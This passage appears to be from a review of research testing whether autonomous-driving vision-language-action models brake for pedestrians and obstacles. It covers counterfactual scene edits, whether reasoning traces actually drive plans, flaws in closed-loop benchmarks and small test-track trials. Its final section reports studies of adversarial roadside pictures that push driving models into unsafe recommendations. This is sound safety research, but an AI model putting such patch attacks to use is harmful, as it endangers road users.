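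The Alpamayo models had more trouble braking for pedestrians than recognising them. In the vast majority of the NVIDIA scenes with an inserted pedestrian, their reasoning traces mentioned her and called for slowing or stopping. Alpamayo 1.5 recognised that the standing pedestrian was in the lane in 60% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 did so in 56%. But by the end of the four seconds, Alpamayo 1.5 had slowed by 13.0 km/h relative to its original plan, and Alpamayo 2 by only 7.7 km/h. When the inserted hazard was a stationary car, Alpamayo 1.5 described it as stationary in only a third of cases and Alpamayo 2 in a quarter. Alpamayo 1.5 most often planned to keep its distance, as if the car were moving.

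### Erasing pedestrians and adding other hazards

Testers can also remove a real pedestrian from a scene and see whether the plan changes. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with three planners without language and three VLAs, including AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5. The car was stationary in most of their 246 NAVSIM scenes, so they also told each model that it was moving at 4 or 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where she would be. They counted a case as genuine avoidance if seeing her moved the plan by at least half a metre and increased the clearance by at least half a metre. Only 15 cases (1.9%) met both conditions.

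The 1.9% may be too low, because clearance is averaged over the whole 2.5-second plan. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s and a pedestrian is standing 8 m ahead. If the car continues at that speed, it hits her and ends up 12 m beyond her, with an average distance from her of 5.2 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it stops 2.7 m short of her, but its average distance is only 3.6 m, so a successful stop would count as moving towards her.

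The study's other results don't have this problem and also show very little reaction. For every model, the median planned distance in those 787 cases changed by no more than 8 cm. In a related test on nuScenes frames, with the speed set to 8 m/s, AutoVLA's plans hit the pedestrian in 32.1% of cases when she was visible and 29.8% when she was erased. DiffusionDrive, a planner without language, had lower rates of 7.6% and 9.2%, mainly because its plans covered half the distance that the human drivers did.

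Yang and colleagues also darkened the images to resemble night, which shouldn't change the correct plan much. On the nuScenes frames, erasing the pedestrian moved the plans only 23 to 47% as far as the darkening did.

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a much wider range of hazards. It uses an image-editing model to add hazards such as collapsed road surfaces and blocked lanes to nuScenes scenes, producing 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. Seven planners entered the marked danger area in 78 to 92% of the edited scenes. Not every entry would be a collision, because some of these areas are off limits only because of a signal or another vehicle's right of way. Unlike the safety change, the entry rate also does not compare the planner's output with a plan that ignores the hazard.

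The study's most useful finding is that larger changes to a driving plan don't necessarily make it safe. Impromptu VLA changed its plans the most, by 2.2 m on average, but 78.9% of its plans were still unsafe. ST-P3, a 2022 planner that doesn't use language, changed its plans by 1.6 m and had the lowest unsafe rate, 78.1%.

### The perception-action binding gap

A model may plan to drive into an obstacle for one of three reasons, each with a different remedy. Cercola and colleagues investigated which one applies to Alpamayo 1.5 by testing three properties:

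- Availability: the model's internal representation of the images contains information about the hazard. If it doesn't, the model needs better vision.
- Authority: a change in the hazard changes the plan enough to matter. If it doesn't, the action component needs a stronger link to what the model has seen.
- Sufficiency: the action component can produce a safe plan when it receives the safety requirement directly. If it can't, it has to learn to brake.

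The term "perception-action binding gap" describes cases where information about the hazard is available and the action component can brake, but the hazard has too little influence on the plan.

In the first test, stationary obstacles stood 8 to 30 m ahead of the car in the CARLA simulator, and each scene was rendered with and without the obstacle. With it present, 58.1% of the planned trajectories entered the space it occupied, which makes them unsafe plans but not collisions. The figure was 65.0% at six other sites with a different layout and appearance.

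A simple linear classifier trained on the model's internal image representation detected the obstacle with an AUC of 0.998, which means that it would rank a random scene with an obstacle above a random empty one 99.8% of the time. Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 m away, the model's planned path ran into it. At 8 m, most plans had the car brake almost to a stop, but too late. The high AUC shows that the information is present in the representation, but the action component may not use it.

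To test how much each input influences the planned path, the researchers took 120 recorded clips of real driving and removed one input at a time. Removing the car's recent motion changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The ratio was about the same in another 120 clips with roadworks, crowds of pedestrians and other unusual events. Some of this difference is expected, because without the recent motion the model no longer has the car's speed, which largely determines how far the car travels in six seconds. The cameras had more influence on steering.

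In 273 moments from real drives with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the object (0.01). Most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, which the car didn't need to brake for, so a good driver's plans might show the same pattern. The CARLA pairs are stronger evidence because the obstacle blocked the lane.

The researchers then let the model control a simulated car in reconstructed real scenes. When the vehicle ahead stopped, the model hit it in 13 of the 24 scenes that required braking, but it never hit the same vehicle when that vehicle drove on. The model slowed by about 2 m/s for the stopped vehicle, but this wasn't enough. In a separate test, the researchers placed a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead in 24 reconstructed scenes. The model had a frontal collision in 13 of the 18 scenes that it had driven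 through without one when the vehicle was absent.

To test whether intervening on the action component was enough to make the model brake, the researchers steered it towards a safe stop without changing the model's weights. When the steering used the obstacle's exact position and length, only 14.5% of plans entered the obstacle, down from 58.1%. All of these failures occurred at 8 m, where a car or lorry left too little room to stop. Roughly a quarter of the original failures were therefore probably unavoidable, and the model was able to brake in the rest.

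### Does the reasoning trace affect the plan?

If the trace controls the plan, replacing "slow down for the pedestrian" with "keep going" should make the car drive on. Theodoridis and colleagues tested this by swapping the traces within each pair. When the pedestrian or car was visible, the Alpamayo models produced safer plans with the trace written for that scene than with the one written for the empty road. But the object's presence in the images had a larger effect than its mention in the trace, and a trace that called for yielding to a pedestrian had less effect when the images showed an empty road.

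The researchers also replaced the model's own trace with an instruction to stop immediately. With the object two seconds ahead, this raised the share of Alpamayo 1.5's plans that avoided a collision by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half of the plans still hit it. For Alpamayo 2, no replacement changed the share by more than 2.6 points.

Cercola and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Swapping traces between their 120 ordinary clips changed the planned distance less than altering any other input they tested. In CARLA, they took a vehicle stopped 8 m ahead and turned it sideways. The share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. Turning the vehicle also changes the image, so this test doesn't isolate the trace's effect.

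The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. In ordinary driving, many traces imply much the same action, so swapping them may change little. In *ReactBench-AD*, every swap exchanged a trace about a hazard for one about a road without it, and the researchers counted safe plans. A plan that only just hits the pedestrian can become safe if it is half a metre shorter, so even a small effect on distance can change the count.

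A third experiment also suggests that the effect is real but limited. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* compares altered traces with paraphrases that keep the meaning, because a model may react to any change of wording. Reversing or replacing the stated decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by 0.5 to 0.6 m more than a paraphrase did, or 14 to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA and another VLA, ORION, mostly reacted more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning.

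In the same study, the researchers erased from the image the object that a model had given as the reason for its action. The new trace never mentioned the object, so the traces depended on the images. But the new trajectory didn't always carry out the manoeuvre described in the new trace.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. A reasoning trace can be functional without being faithful, or faithful without being functional. For instance, writing "yield" might improve the plan even if the stated reason for yielding is wrong.

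One study compared two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 samples, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several outputs and learns from a score. An annotator judged whether each reasoning trace matched the scene. The later version often planned better even when its trace was equal to or worse than the earlier version's.

They then trained another planner with an extra reward for consistency between the scene, the trace and the trajectory. A language model judged 61% of its outputs fully consistent, compared with 43% for the same planner trained only to match recorded trajectories. The average distance from the recorded path rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 m.

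Foutter and colleagues tested whether this helps with rare hazards by using a language model to insert fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 real scenes. They used the same kind of model to judge the responses.

| Model | Trace responds to the hazard | Trajectory responds | Both respond, for the same reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for consistency | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained on trajectories only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
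| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The last column covers only about five scenes for the first model and three for each of the others, too few to show that the training helped. In the first column, Alpamayo 1.5's traces contained an appropriate response to only one hazard in six, although they mentioned most of the inserted pedestrians in *ReactBench-AD*. Failing to recognise more unusual hazards may be as much of a problem as failing to brake for them.

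### Two ways to make the models brake

Emergency braking is rare in recorded driving, so a model trained on recordings has few chances to learn it. More training on ordinary driving can weaken the reaction. Theodoridis and colleagues tested ReCogDrive after each of its three training stages, at speeds below 20 km/h and with a stationary car two seconds ahead. Its NAVSIM driving score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8, while its safety change fell from +10.4 to +4.9 and then +3.3 points. The first two versions used different action components, which may explain part of the drop from +10.4 to +4.9.

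Reinforcement learning on edited scenes would probably not have fixed this. It strengthens good plans that the model already produces, and ReCogDrive almost never produced one. Even when the model generated 32 plans per scene, the training would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3% of scenes.

The researchers therefore constructed the correct plans themselves. Each one follows the recorded path but brakes at a constant rate to stop one metre before the object:

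$$a = \min\left(\frac{v_0^2}{2\,\Delta s},\ 8\ \text{m/s}^2\right),$$

where $v_0$ is the car's speed and $\Delta s$ is the distance to the stopping point. At 30 km/h with 11 m to stop, for example, the plan brakes at 3.2 m/s².

They fine-tuned only ReCogDrive's action component, starting from the version before reinforcement learning. A third of the training scenes had an object in the car's path. Another third had the same kinds of object beside the path, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake for anything that looked pasted in. The rest were unedited.

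| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety change, inserted pedestrians and cars | +0.5 points | +41.4 points |
| Safety change, inserted animals (not in training) | +0.1 points | +28.1 points |
| Safe plans, real stationary vehicle ahead | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| NAVSIM score for ordinary driving | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The improvement is large for 276 training steps, and the animal result suggests that the model learned something more general than braking for people and cars. Fine-tuning didn't change the language model, so much of the information needed to brake must already have been available. However, almost half of the plans for real stationary vehicles were unsafe. The fine-tuned model also hasn't been tested in closed loop, and the earlier AutoVLA result shows that fewer colliding plans don't guarantee fewer collisions.

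Cercola and colleagues' repair needs no training. Alpamayo's action component refines random noise into a trajectory over several steps, and their guidance adds a correction to each one:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\,v_\theta(x_k) - \eta_k\nabla_x E(x_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the partly formed trajectory, $\Delta t$ is the step size and $v_\theta$ is the model's own refinement. $E$ is a penalty that grows as the trajectory runs past a safe stopping point, and $\eta_k$ sets the strength of the correction. The calculation adds 3.8 milliseconds to a planning time of 2.3 seconds.

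Guidance with exact obstacle geometry reduced unsafe plans from 58.1% to 14.5% and prevented all 13 collisions in the closed-loop scenes that required braking. The median gap to the stopped vehicle was 18 m, so the car stopped much earlier than necessary.

The guidance depends on information that a real car may not have. For the 14.5% result and the closed-loop test, the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and left the guidance on throughout. A car with this information could also pass it to a conventional emergency braking system, so these tests are more useful as a diagnosis than as a finished safeguard.

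A detector also estimated the obstacle's presence and distance from the model's own image representation. At the new CARLA sites, using these estimates reduced unsafe plans from 65.0% to 11.7%, while exact geometry reduced them to 6.0%. The detector stopped working on the reconstructed real scenes. Even after retraining, it distinguished vehicles from an empty road better than stopped vehicles from moving ones, so it could make a car brake for normal traffic on a highway.

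### Are the tests fair?

Some of the Alpamayo models' traces mention the inserted pedestrians, which counts against the objection that the models ignore inserted objects because they look artificial. For ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM, Theodoridis and colleagues used 308 real images of a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 m ahead and changed only the speed data, so that the car appeared about to hit it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, at most 1% of the plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² would have been enough. At two seconds, 23 to 29% were safe.

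These scenes aren't fully natural either. The car was almost stationary when the images were recorded, so the models were given a speed that a human driver would be unlikely to have so close to a queue. But Yang and colleagues, who erased real pedestrians instead of inserting artificial ones, also found weak reactions. The different kinds of editing are unlikely to have all produced the same result by accident.

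A second objection is that a single bad plan needn't cause a crash, because the car soon replaces it with another. *ReactBench-AD* also puts the car closer to the hazard, and at a higher speed, than it would be if the model had reacted earlier. For both reasons, the 62% is not an estimate of how often Alpamayo 1.5 would hit a pedestrian. In the closed-loop tests by Cercola and colleagues, the model approached stopped vehicles under its own control and could replan repeatedly, so those tests address the objection for stopped vehicles but not for pedestrians.

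A more serious limitation is that *ReactBench-AD* only tests speeds up to 40 km/h, and nothing in its results suggests that the models would react better at higher speeds. For ReCogDrive and SimWAM, the safety change was already close to zero above 20 km/h. None of these experiments tests whether a model would steer away from a highway barrier. The results for steering could be different, since Cercola and colleagues found that the cameras influence steering more than braking.

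The detailed evidence also comes from only a few models. Cercola and colleagues ran their full diagnosis only on Alpamayo 1.5, and Alpamayo 2 comes from the same developer. They ran smaller checks on two other models. Senna, which outputs a decision such as "decelerate" instead of a trajectory, slowed or stopped in 12% of cases both with and without a stopped vehicle ahead, even though it often mentioned the vehicle. How often it braked did depend on the speed the researchers gave it as input.

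VaVAM plans from video without language or speed data. In the open-loop test, its plans entered obstacles less often than those of Alpamayo 1.5. In closed loop, it collided as often as Alpamayo 1.5 and left the road in most runs. When the researchers gave it the same frame repeatedly instead of a video, its plans never entered the obstacle because they were too short to reach it.

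## Do good test scores predict safe driving when the model controls the car?

VaVAM looked safer than Alpamayo 1.5 on fixed input, but the two models collided equally often when they controlled the car. In control, a model's actions affect its next input, so it must also handle situations created by its own mistakes.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model produces an unsafe plan in 1% of frames when the images show what a careful driver would see. An open-loop test measures that 1%. The result of a closed-loop test depends on what the model does after a mistake. If it always recovers by the next frame, about 1% of frames will be unsafe, however long the drive lasts. If it never recovers, the expected share of unsafe frames is

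$$1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\varepsilon)^{t},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the 1% chance of a first mistake in each frame and $T$ is the number of frames. At two frames per second, the share is 4% over four seconds and 50% over 79 seconds.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Competent drivers seldom drift half out of their lane or end up too close to the car ahead, so a model that has learned from recordings of their driving has seen few examples of how to recover from these positions and finds it hard to do so.

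A later plan can also correct a bad one, so the collision rate can be higher or lower than the open-loop failure rate.

### From a single plan to a whole drive

The main benchmarks differ in how much of the driving they leave to the model.

| Test | What the model does | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | Plans four seconds once, from a real image | Safety checks multiplied by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort |
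| NAVSIM v2 | Does the same, then plans again from nearby positions | As above, with more checks |
| Bench2Drive | Drives 220 routes in CARLA | Share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties |
| AlpaSim | Drives through reconstructed real scenes | Varies; reports include collisions, road departures and progress |
| NavSafe-∞ | Drives through 280 photorealistic scenarios based on real driving logs | Share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty |

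In NAVSIM v1, software moves a simulated car along the model's plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, give the formula for the score:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to collision, EP for progress and C for comfort. Each runs from 0 to 1, and leaderboards multiply the combined score by 100. Failing NC or DAC can reduce the whole score to zero. A plan that passes every check but makes half the expected progress scores 79, and one that never moves can still score 58. NAVSIM checks the plan for collisions, so it counts unsafe plans rather than crashes by a car the model was driving.

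The second stage of NAVSIM v2 uses images that software renders from positions the car could plausibly have reached. Other vehicles now react to the car. The score adds checks for red lights and driving direction, and terms for lane keeping and smoother driving. The second stage partly tests recovery, but Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) point out in *Driving on Memory* that the new starting positions all comply with the traffic rules, so the model never has to continue from a bad situation it caused.

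Bench2Drive reports a success rate, which is the share of routes that the model finishes without an infraction, and a driving score, which gives partial credit. CARLA's standard penalty for hitting a pedestrian multiplies the driving score by 0.5, so a car that hits someone and then completes the route without another infraction scores 50. A car that drives half the route without an infraction and then stops also scores 50. Testers therefore have to look up collisions separately to assess pedestrian safety.

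NavSafe-∞ uses the same kind of product, and its scenarios cover 28 categories of safety-relevant events. Zhang and colleagues report that a version of ReCogDrive trained only to imitate human driving had a driving score of 49.9 and a success rate of 29%.

The AlpaSim results show that a score can improve without a drop in collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 started eight candidate plans at each query, and a simple linear readout of its internal state chose which one to finish. With four cameras, the readout's choice was 13.6% closer to the recorded human path in open-loop tests than a random choice. In 300 closed-loop runs, a score based on progress rose from 0.54 to 0.57, but 14 runs had a collision, compared with 12 for the random choice, which is no detectable difference. The car left the road much more often than it collided, in 28% of runs with the readout and 30% without it.

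### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven existing models in one closed-loop simulator. Each model replanned every half second for eight seconds on scenes from NAVSIM's harder test set. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by the time-averaged NAVSIM v2 score without its progress term. The table compares some of the results with the NAVSIM v1 scores that Löwens and colleagues list.

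| Driver | NAVSIM v1 | BridgeSim |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.8 | 91.1 |
| RAP | 93.8 | 52.1 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 42.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.0 | 43.3 |
| LEAD (NAVSIM version) | 86.4 | 26.3 |

NAVSIM v1 and BridgeSim use different scales and sets of scenes, but human driving scores above 90 on both. RAP and DrivoR score almost as high as human driving on NAVSIM v1, but get about half the human score in BridgeSim.

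The study's only language-based model, Alpamayo-R1, is not in the table. Its driving score was 37.8, and it completed 60% of the route on average. Among the safety checks, it fell furthest behind the human driver on staying within the drivable area, scoring 76.5 against 99.2. The gap was much smaller for avoiding at-fault collisions (95.0 against 98.2), so the low driving score does not mean that the model constantly hit other road users.

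Some of the shortfall comes from the simulator's images, which look different from the real photographs that models such as Alpamayo-R1 learned from. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to translate the models' internal representation of the simulated images into a more familiar form. This recovered much of the lost planning accuracy but did not by itself prevent failures when the models controlled the car.

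They attribute most of the gap to how planners choose between candidate trajectories. One experiment compared planners using their own learned scoring with planners given the simulator's actual score for each candidate. The difference in driving score between the two widened once the run lasted longer than the four-second plan, so the planners had often generated a better trajectory and then rejected it. A better scoring method, combined with a rule to keep the old plan unless a new one is better, raised RAP's score from 52.1 to 80.9. That method needs an accurate map and the motion of surrounding vehicles, which a real car would have to estimate.

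The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores also fell sharply when runs became longer than the plan. Zhao and colleagues calculated it from only five planners, none of which used language, so its exact value is very uncertain. Comparing two versions of the same planner gives more convincing evidence. DiffusionDriveV2 is a version of DiffusionDrive trained further with reinforcement learning on an open-loop reward. It scores higher than the original on NAVSIM but lower in BridgeSim, where it scores 29.8 and the original scores 43.3.

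### How far can a planner get without seeing the traffic?

To investigate what NAVSIM scores depend on, Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera view of the current scene with stored representations from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same place. The planner still received the car's speed and a route command. These inputs could indicate that there was a crosswalk ahead or that the street was usually busy, but not whether anyone was crossing.

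| Test | Cameras | Memory only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM v2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, ordinary closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM v1, the planner without cameras scores higher than two VLAs with cameras, ReCogDrive (90.8) and AutoVLA (89.1). It scores 98.3 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 99.0 for DrivoR with cameras. A planner that cannot detect pedestrians would therefore pass NAVSIM's collision check almost every time.

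One main reason is that the car's initial speed and acceleration often show that the human driver was already braking, and continuing to brake is usually enough over four seconds. The other is that the planner drives more slowly where its memories suggest dense traffic, so it makes somewhat less progress but avoids many conflicts.

Memorised test locations are unlikely to explain the performance of DrivoR's camera version. When the researchers retrained it without any data from Pittsburgh and tested it only there, its NAVSIM v2 score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7.

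Bench2Drive is much harder to drive from memory. Every scenario starts with the car standing still, so its initial speed doesn't help predict what it should do next, and the routes take far longer than four seconds. The planner completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. These included all five routes in which another vehicle cuts in from a highway on-ramp, which the planner passed because it always slowed down before the merge. Passing those routes is therefore no evidence that a model detected the other vehicle.

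Longer runs alone don't solve the problem. HUGSIM episodes lasted up to 56 seconds, yet the planner without cameras did nearly as well as the one with them. The routes are mostly straight and seldom require a reaction to anyone. In RealEngine's tests with added road users who weren't in the original recording, DrivoR scored 53.8 with cameras but only 28.1 from memory. There were only 21 of these tests, but like counterfactual pairs, they support the rule that a test of reactions must include something the model couldn't have predicted.

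### When the test software helps with the driving

A full-control test is only informative if the model really controls the car. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes replaces a model's steering with its own. The controller calculates one steering angle towards a point on the model's planned path and another towards a point on the prescribed route, and it uses the route angle if that angle is smaller or if the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, it used the route angle in more than half of all frames.

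The researchers switched off this feature and reran UniAD and VAD on Dev10, a subset of ten Bench2Drive routes. They also tested a car that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 18 km/h and steers along the route.

| Driver | Default controller | Model's own steering | Own steering and corrected route points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-speed car | 48.57 | | |
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
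| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |

Under the default rules, two well-known planners, UniAD and VAD, beat a car driving blind by less than five points. When UniAD had to steer for itself, it lost most of its score and its success rate fell from 30% to zero. VAD's results hardly changed. The results in the last column are also corrected for a mismatch in the route information. The next route point was typically about 5 m ahead of the car in training, but 65 m ahead for UniAD and 17 m for VAD in the test.

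Dev10 has only ten routes, so a single route changes the success rate by ten percentage points. On all 220 routes, UniAD scored 37.6 with both corrections. Löwens and colleagues list its earlier published result as 45.8, so the loss appears considerably smaller on the full benchmark than on Dev10.

The comfort score has a different fault. Bench2Drive divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if six measures of acceleration and rotation stay within limits. The software assumed ten measurements per second when there were twenty, and compared rotation in degrees with limits in radians. As a result, segments almost always failed if the car was moving and always passed if it was stationary. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time the car stood still. UniAD and VAD, which were stationary for nearly half the time, had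 the highest comfort scores.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the calculation by scoring comfort per stretch of road instead of per second, which reduced the correlation to 0.06. The correction matters for safety because comfort scores can influence which model a developer prefers, and stopping for no reason is dangerous on a highway.

Of the eight models, only UniAD and VAD are exposed to the steering fault, and neither uses language. The comfort fault affects all eight, including the language-based SimLingo and Orion. Correcting it raised Orion's comfort score from 14.8 to 76.0, the highest of the eight, and lowered SimLingo's from 31.7 to 25.9, the lowest. The researchers did not check whether the other six models, including SimLingo and Orion, also receive unfamiliar route points.

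### New hazards in familiar towns

Even a sound closed-loop score applies only to the scenarios in the benchmark. In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested two of the strongest Bench2Drive models on 100 new scenarios, set in CARLA towns that were in the models' training data. The driving score of SimLingo, a VLA that uses only cameras, fell from 85.1 on Bench2Drive to 41.0. The score of LEAD, which has no language model but adds lidar and radar, fell from 94.7 to 40.0.

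| Scenario | Routes | SimLingo: routes with a collision | LEAD: routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 34 | 27 |
| Jaywalking pedestrians | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Hidden pedestrians and other vulnerable road users | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| All | 100 | 45 | 43 |

These simulated collisions include those with vehicles and roadside objects, so 45% is not the rate at which SimLingo hit pedestrians. Three quarters of the routes are work zones, so the overall score mostly reflects performance there. SimLingo's driving score was much higher on routes with hidden pedestrians (69.7) than in work zones (33.3). The groups of pedestrian routes are too small to establish that either model is safer.

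In work zones, both models had trouble working out where to drive when barrels narrowed or moved the lane. SimLingo struggled most on stormy nights, when it hit fixed objects on 16 of 33 routes, compared with 6 of 34 on clear days. LEAD hit them on 7 of 33 stormy-night routes and 9 of 34 clear-day routes. Sahu and colleagues suggest that lidar and radar helped LEAD in the dark. This is plausible, although the two models differ in many other ways.

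One stormy-night scenario shows how late the models could respond to pedestrians. A child running across the road became visible to SimLingo 0.65 seconds before it hit the child at 36 km/h. A car at that speed covers 6.5 m in that time and needs 6.2 m to stop at 8 m/s², even if it brakes immediately. SimLingo therefore had almost no chance to stop, and its main mistake was approaching too fast in poor visibility. LEAD had 1.2 seconds and was travelling more slowly, so it could probably have stopped, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 21 km/h.

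SimLingo ran red lights on six routes and LEAD on three. Seven of these nine routes were driven on clear days, which suggests that poor visibility was not the cause. Sahu and colleagues attribute the failures to a weakness in understanding traffic signals. Nine cases are too few to show that the models are worse in daylight.

The study also proposes a SafeDriving Score, which penalises hitting work-zone objects and failing to brake before a collision. SimLingo scored 15.3 and LEAD 11.9. The added penalties are sensible, but the score also includes a comfort multiplier, measured over 20-frame segments, so standing still can raise the score, as in Bench2Drive. The separate counts of collisions and infractions are more useful.

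Fail2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, compares ordinary routes with matching versions that contain unfamiliar events. *AutoAgent0* (2026) cites an average performance drop of 16.3% across seven models. SimLingo's driving score fell from 82.6 to 71.7, while its success rate fell from 79% to 55%. Because the driving score gives partial credit, it understates the drop in how often the car completes a route without an infraction.

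### From simulation to a test track

Luo and colleagues, who simulated pedestrians walking out from behind parked vehicles, also put three versions of ReCogDrive in a real van. The first was the original model. The second had extra training on fixed images from simulated approaches. The third had the same extra training, followed by closed-loop training in which the model drove in the simulator and a rule-based driver supplied the plan it should have made at each position it reached.

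The tests used a Ford E-Transit van in an empty car park. Someone used a rope to pull a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board from behind a parked vehicle and across the van's path. Each version controlled the van's speed in five runs with the dummy and five without it. A run counted as a safe passage if the safety driver did not have to brake because of a collision risk.

| Version | Simulation: pedestrian collisions | Simulation: safe passages | Track: safe passages |
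|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.6% | 15.3% | 1 of 5 |
| Trained on fixed images | 9.8% | 42.9% | 4 of 5 |
| Then trained in closed loop | 4.9% | 85.9% | 2 of 5 |

Different versions performed best in the simulator and on the track. In 163 simulated approaches, the version with closed-loop training had twice as many safe passages as the version trained only on fixed images, but on the track it had half as many.

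However, five runs per version are weak evidence. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.21 for 1 of 5 against 4 of 5. If the two versions were equally safe, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. For 4 of 5 against 2 of 5, the p-value is about 0.52. Ten runs per version with the same proportions would have reduced the first p-value to about 0.02, so a second day of track testing could have resolved much of the uncertainty.

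The speed measurements help explain the results. With the original version, the van was travelling at a median of 4.0 m/s when the dummy appeared, with 1.9 seconds left before the crossing point. At that speed, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time even after a delay of about 1.6 seconds. The model took about 0.8 seconds to compute a plan, so stopping was probably possible, but the van slowed by only 1.0 m/s. With the version trained on fixed images, the van had already slowed to 2.9 m/s when the dummy appeared and had 3.6 seconds left. It then slowed by another 1.7 m/s. No version brought the van to a full stop.

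The three versions may not have faced quite the same conditions. If the remaining times were calculated assuming constant speed, the dummy appeared about 10 m ahead of the version trained on fixed images and about 8 m ahead of the other two.

### What the recorded frames showed

Luo and colleagues also compared the versions on identical images. The rule-based driver drove the van past the dummy six times and past the parked vehicle alone three times. The researchers then ran every version on the recorded frames and checked whether the van would have hit the dummy if it had followed that version's plan. Failures in this test are unsafe plans rather than collisions, because none of the versions was driving.

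| Version | Colliding plans, simulated frames | Colliding plans, van recordings | Braked more once the dummy was visible, van recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.0% | 21.9% | 51% |
| Trained on fixed images | 23.5% | 1.1% | 49% |
| Then trained in closed loop | 46.6% | 35.5% | 44% |

The version trained on fixed images almost never produced a plan that would hit the dummy, which fits its better result on the track. But it was no more likely than the original to brake harder when the dummy appeared. Some of the improvement came from plans that covered less distance in general. In the recordings without the dummy, its plans covered 72% of the rule-based driver's distance, compared with 83% for the original.

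The version with closed-loop training produced more plans with collisions than the original on the van's recordings, although it passed safely one more time on the track. The researchers say the training may have improved only the first half second of each plan, because the simulated car carried out only that part before the model replanned. The collision check, however, uses the whole plan. The later part could also matter in the van because computing a plan takes 0.8 seconds. If the plan starts when the camera records the image, its first half second has passed before the computation finishes.

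Steering may also be part of the explanation. In simulation, the version trained on fixed images hit a pedestrian in 10% of approaches and passed safely in 43%. The other 47% failed in other ways, such as hitting the parked vehicle, drifting more than two metres off the route or failing to get past. Closed-loop training removed most of these other failures. On the track, the model controlled only the speed, so better steering could not affect the result.

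The recordings also revealed problems in the other two models that the simulator had missed. After training on fixed images, AutoVLA braked unnecessarily in 1.3% of simulated frames without a pedestrian, but in 12.8% of such frames from the van. LAW, the planner without language, had hardly moved before training. Afterward, it braked unnecessarily in only 0.6% of the simulated frames but in all of those from the van.

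## How often do misleading roadside images change the model's decision?

The van tests included nothing meant to deceive the model, but on a public road a model may encounter an adversarial patch, a picture designed to change its output. Two studies from Clemson University by Fernandez and colleagues put such pictures on a simulated bus shelter and billboard and measured how often three driving VLMs gave a dangerous recommendation. The comparison study compares the models, and the transfer study tests whether an image made for one model also misleads the others. The percentages in both studies are rates of errors in the models' text output, and neither study reports unsafe trajectories or collisions.

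### The two scenes and the main results

Both studies use the CARLA simulator. In the crosswalk scene, the ego vehicle approaches at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses. An advertising panel on a bus shelter shows a 1 m by 1 m picture, visible from about 30 m. In the highway scene, the ego vehicle travels at 85 km/h in the right-hand lane, beside a concrete barrier. A billboard shows a 2 m by 1 m picture, visible from about 80 m.

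The researchers queried Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD on a frame every half second. A frame with a picture present counts as a failure if the model recommends accelerating at the crosswalk or turning right, towards the barrier, on the highway. The table shows the results of the comparison study.

| Model | Unsafe recommendations without a picture | Crosswalk, with picture | Highway, with picture | Both scenes, with picture |
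|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% |

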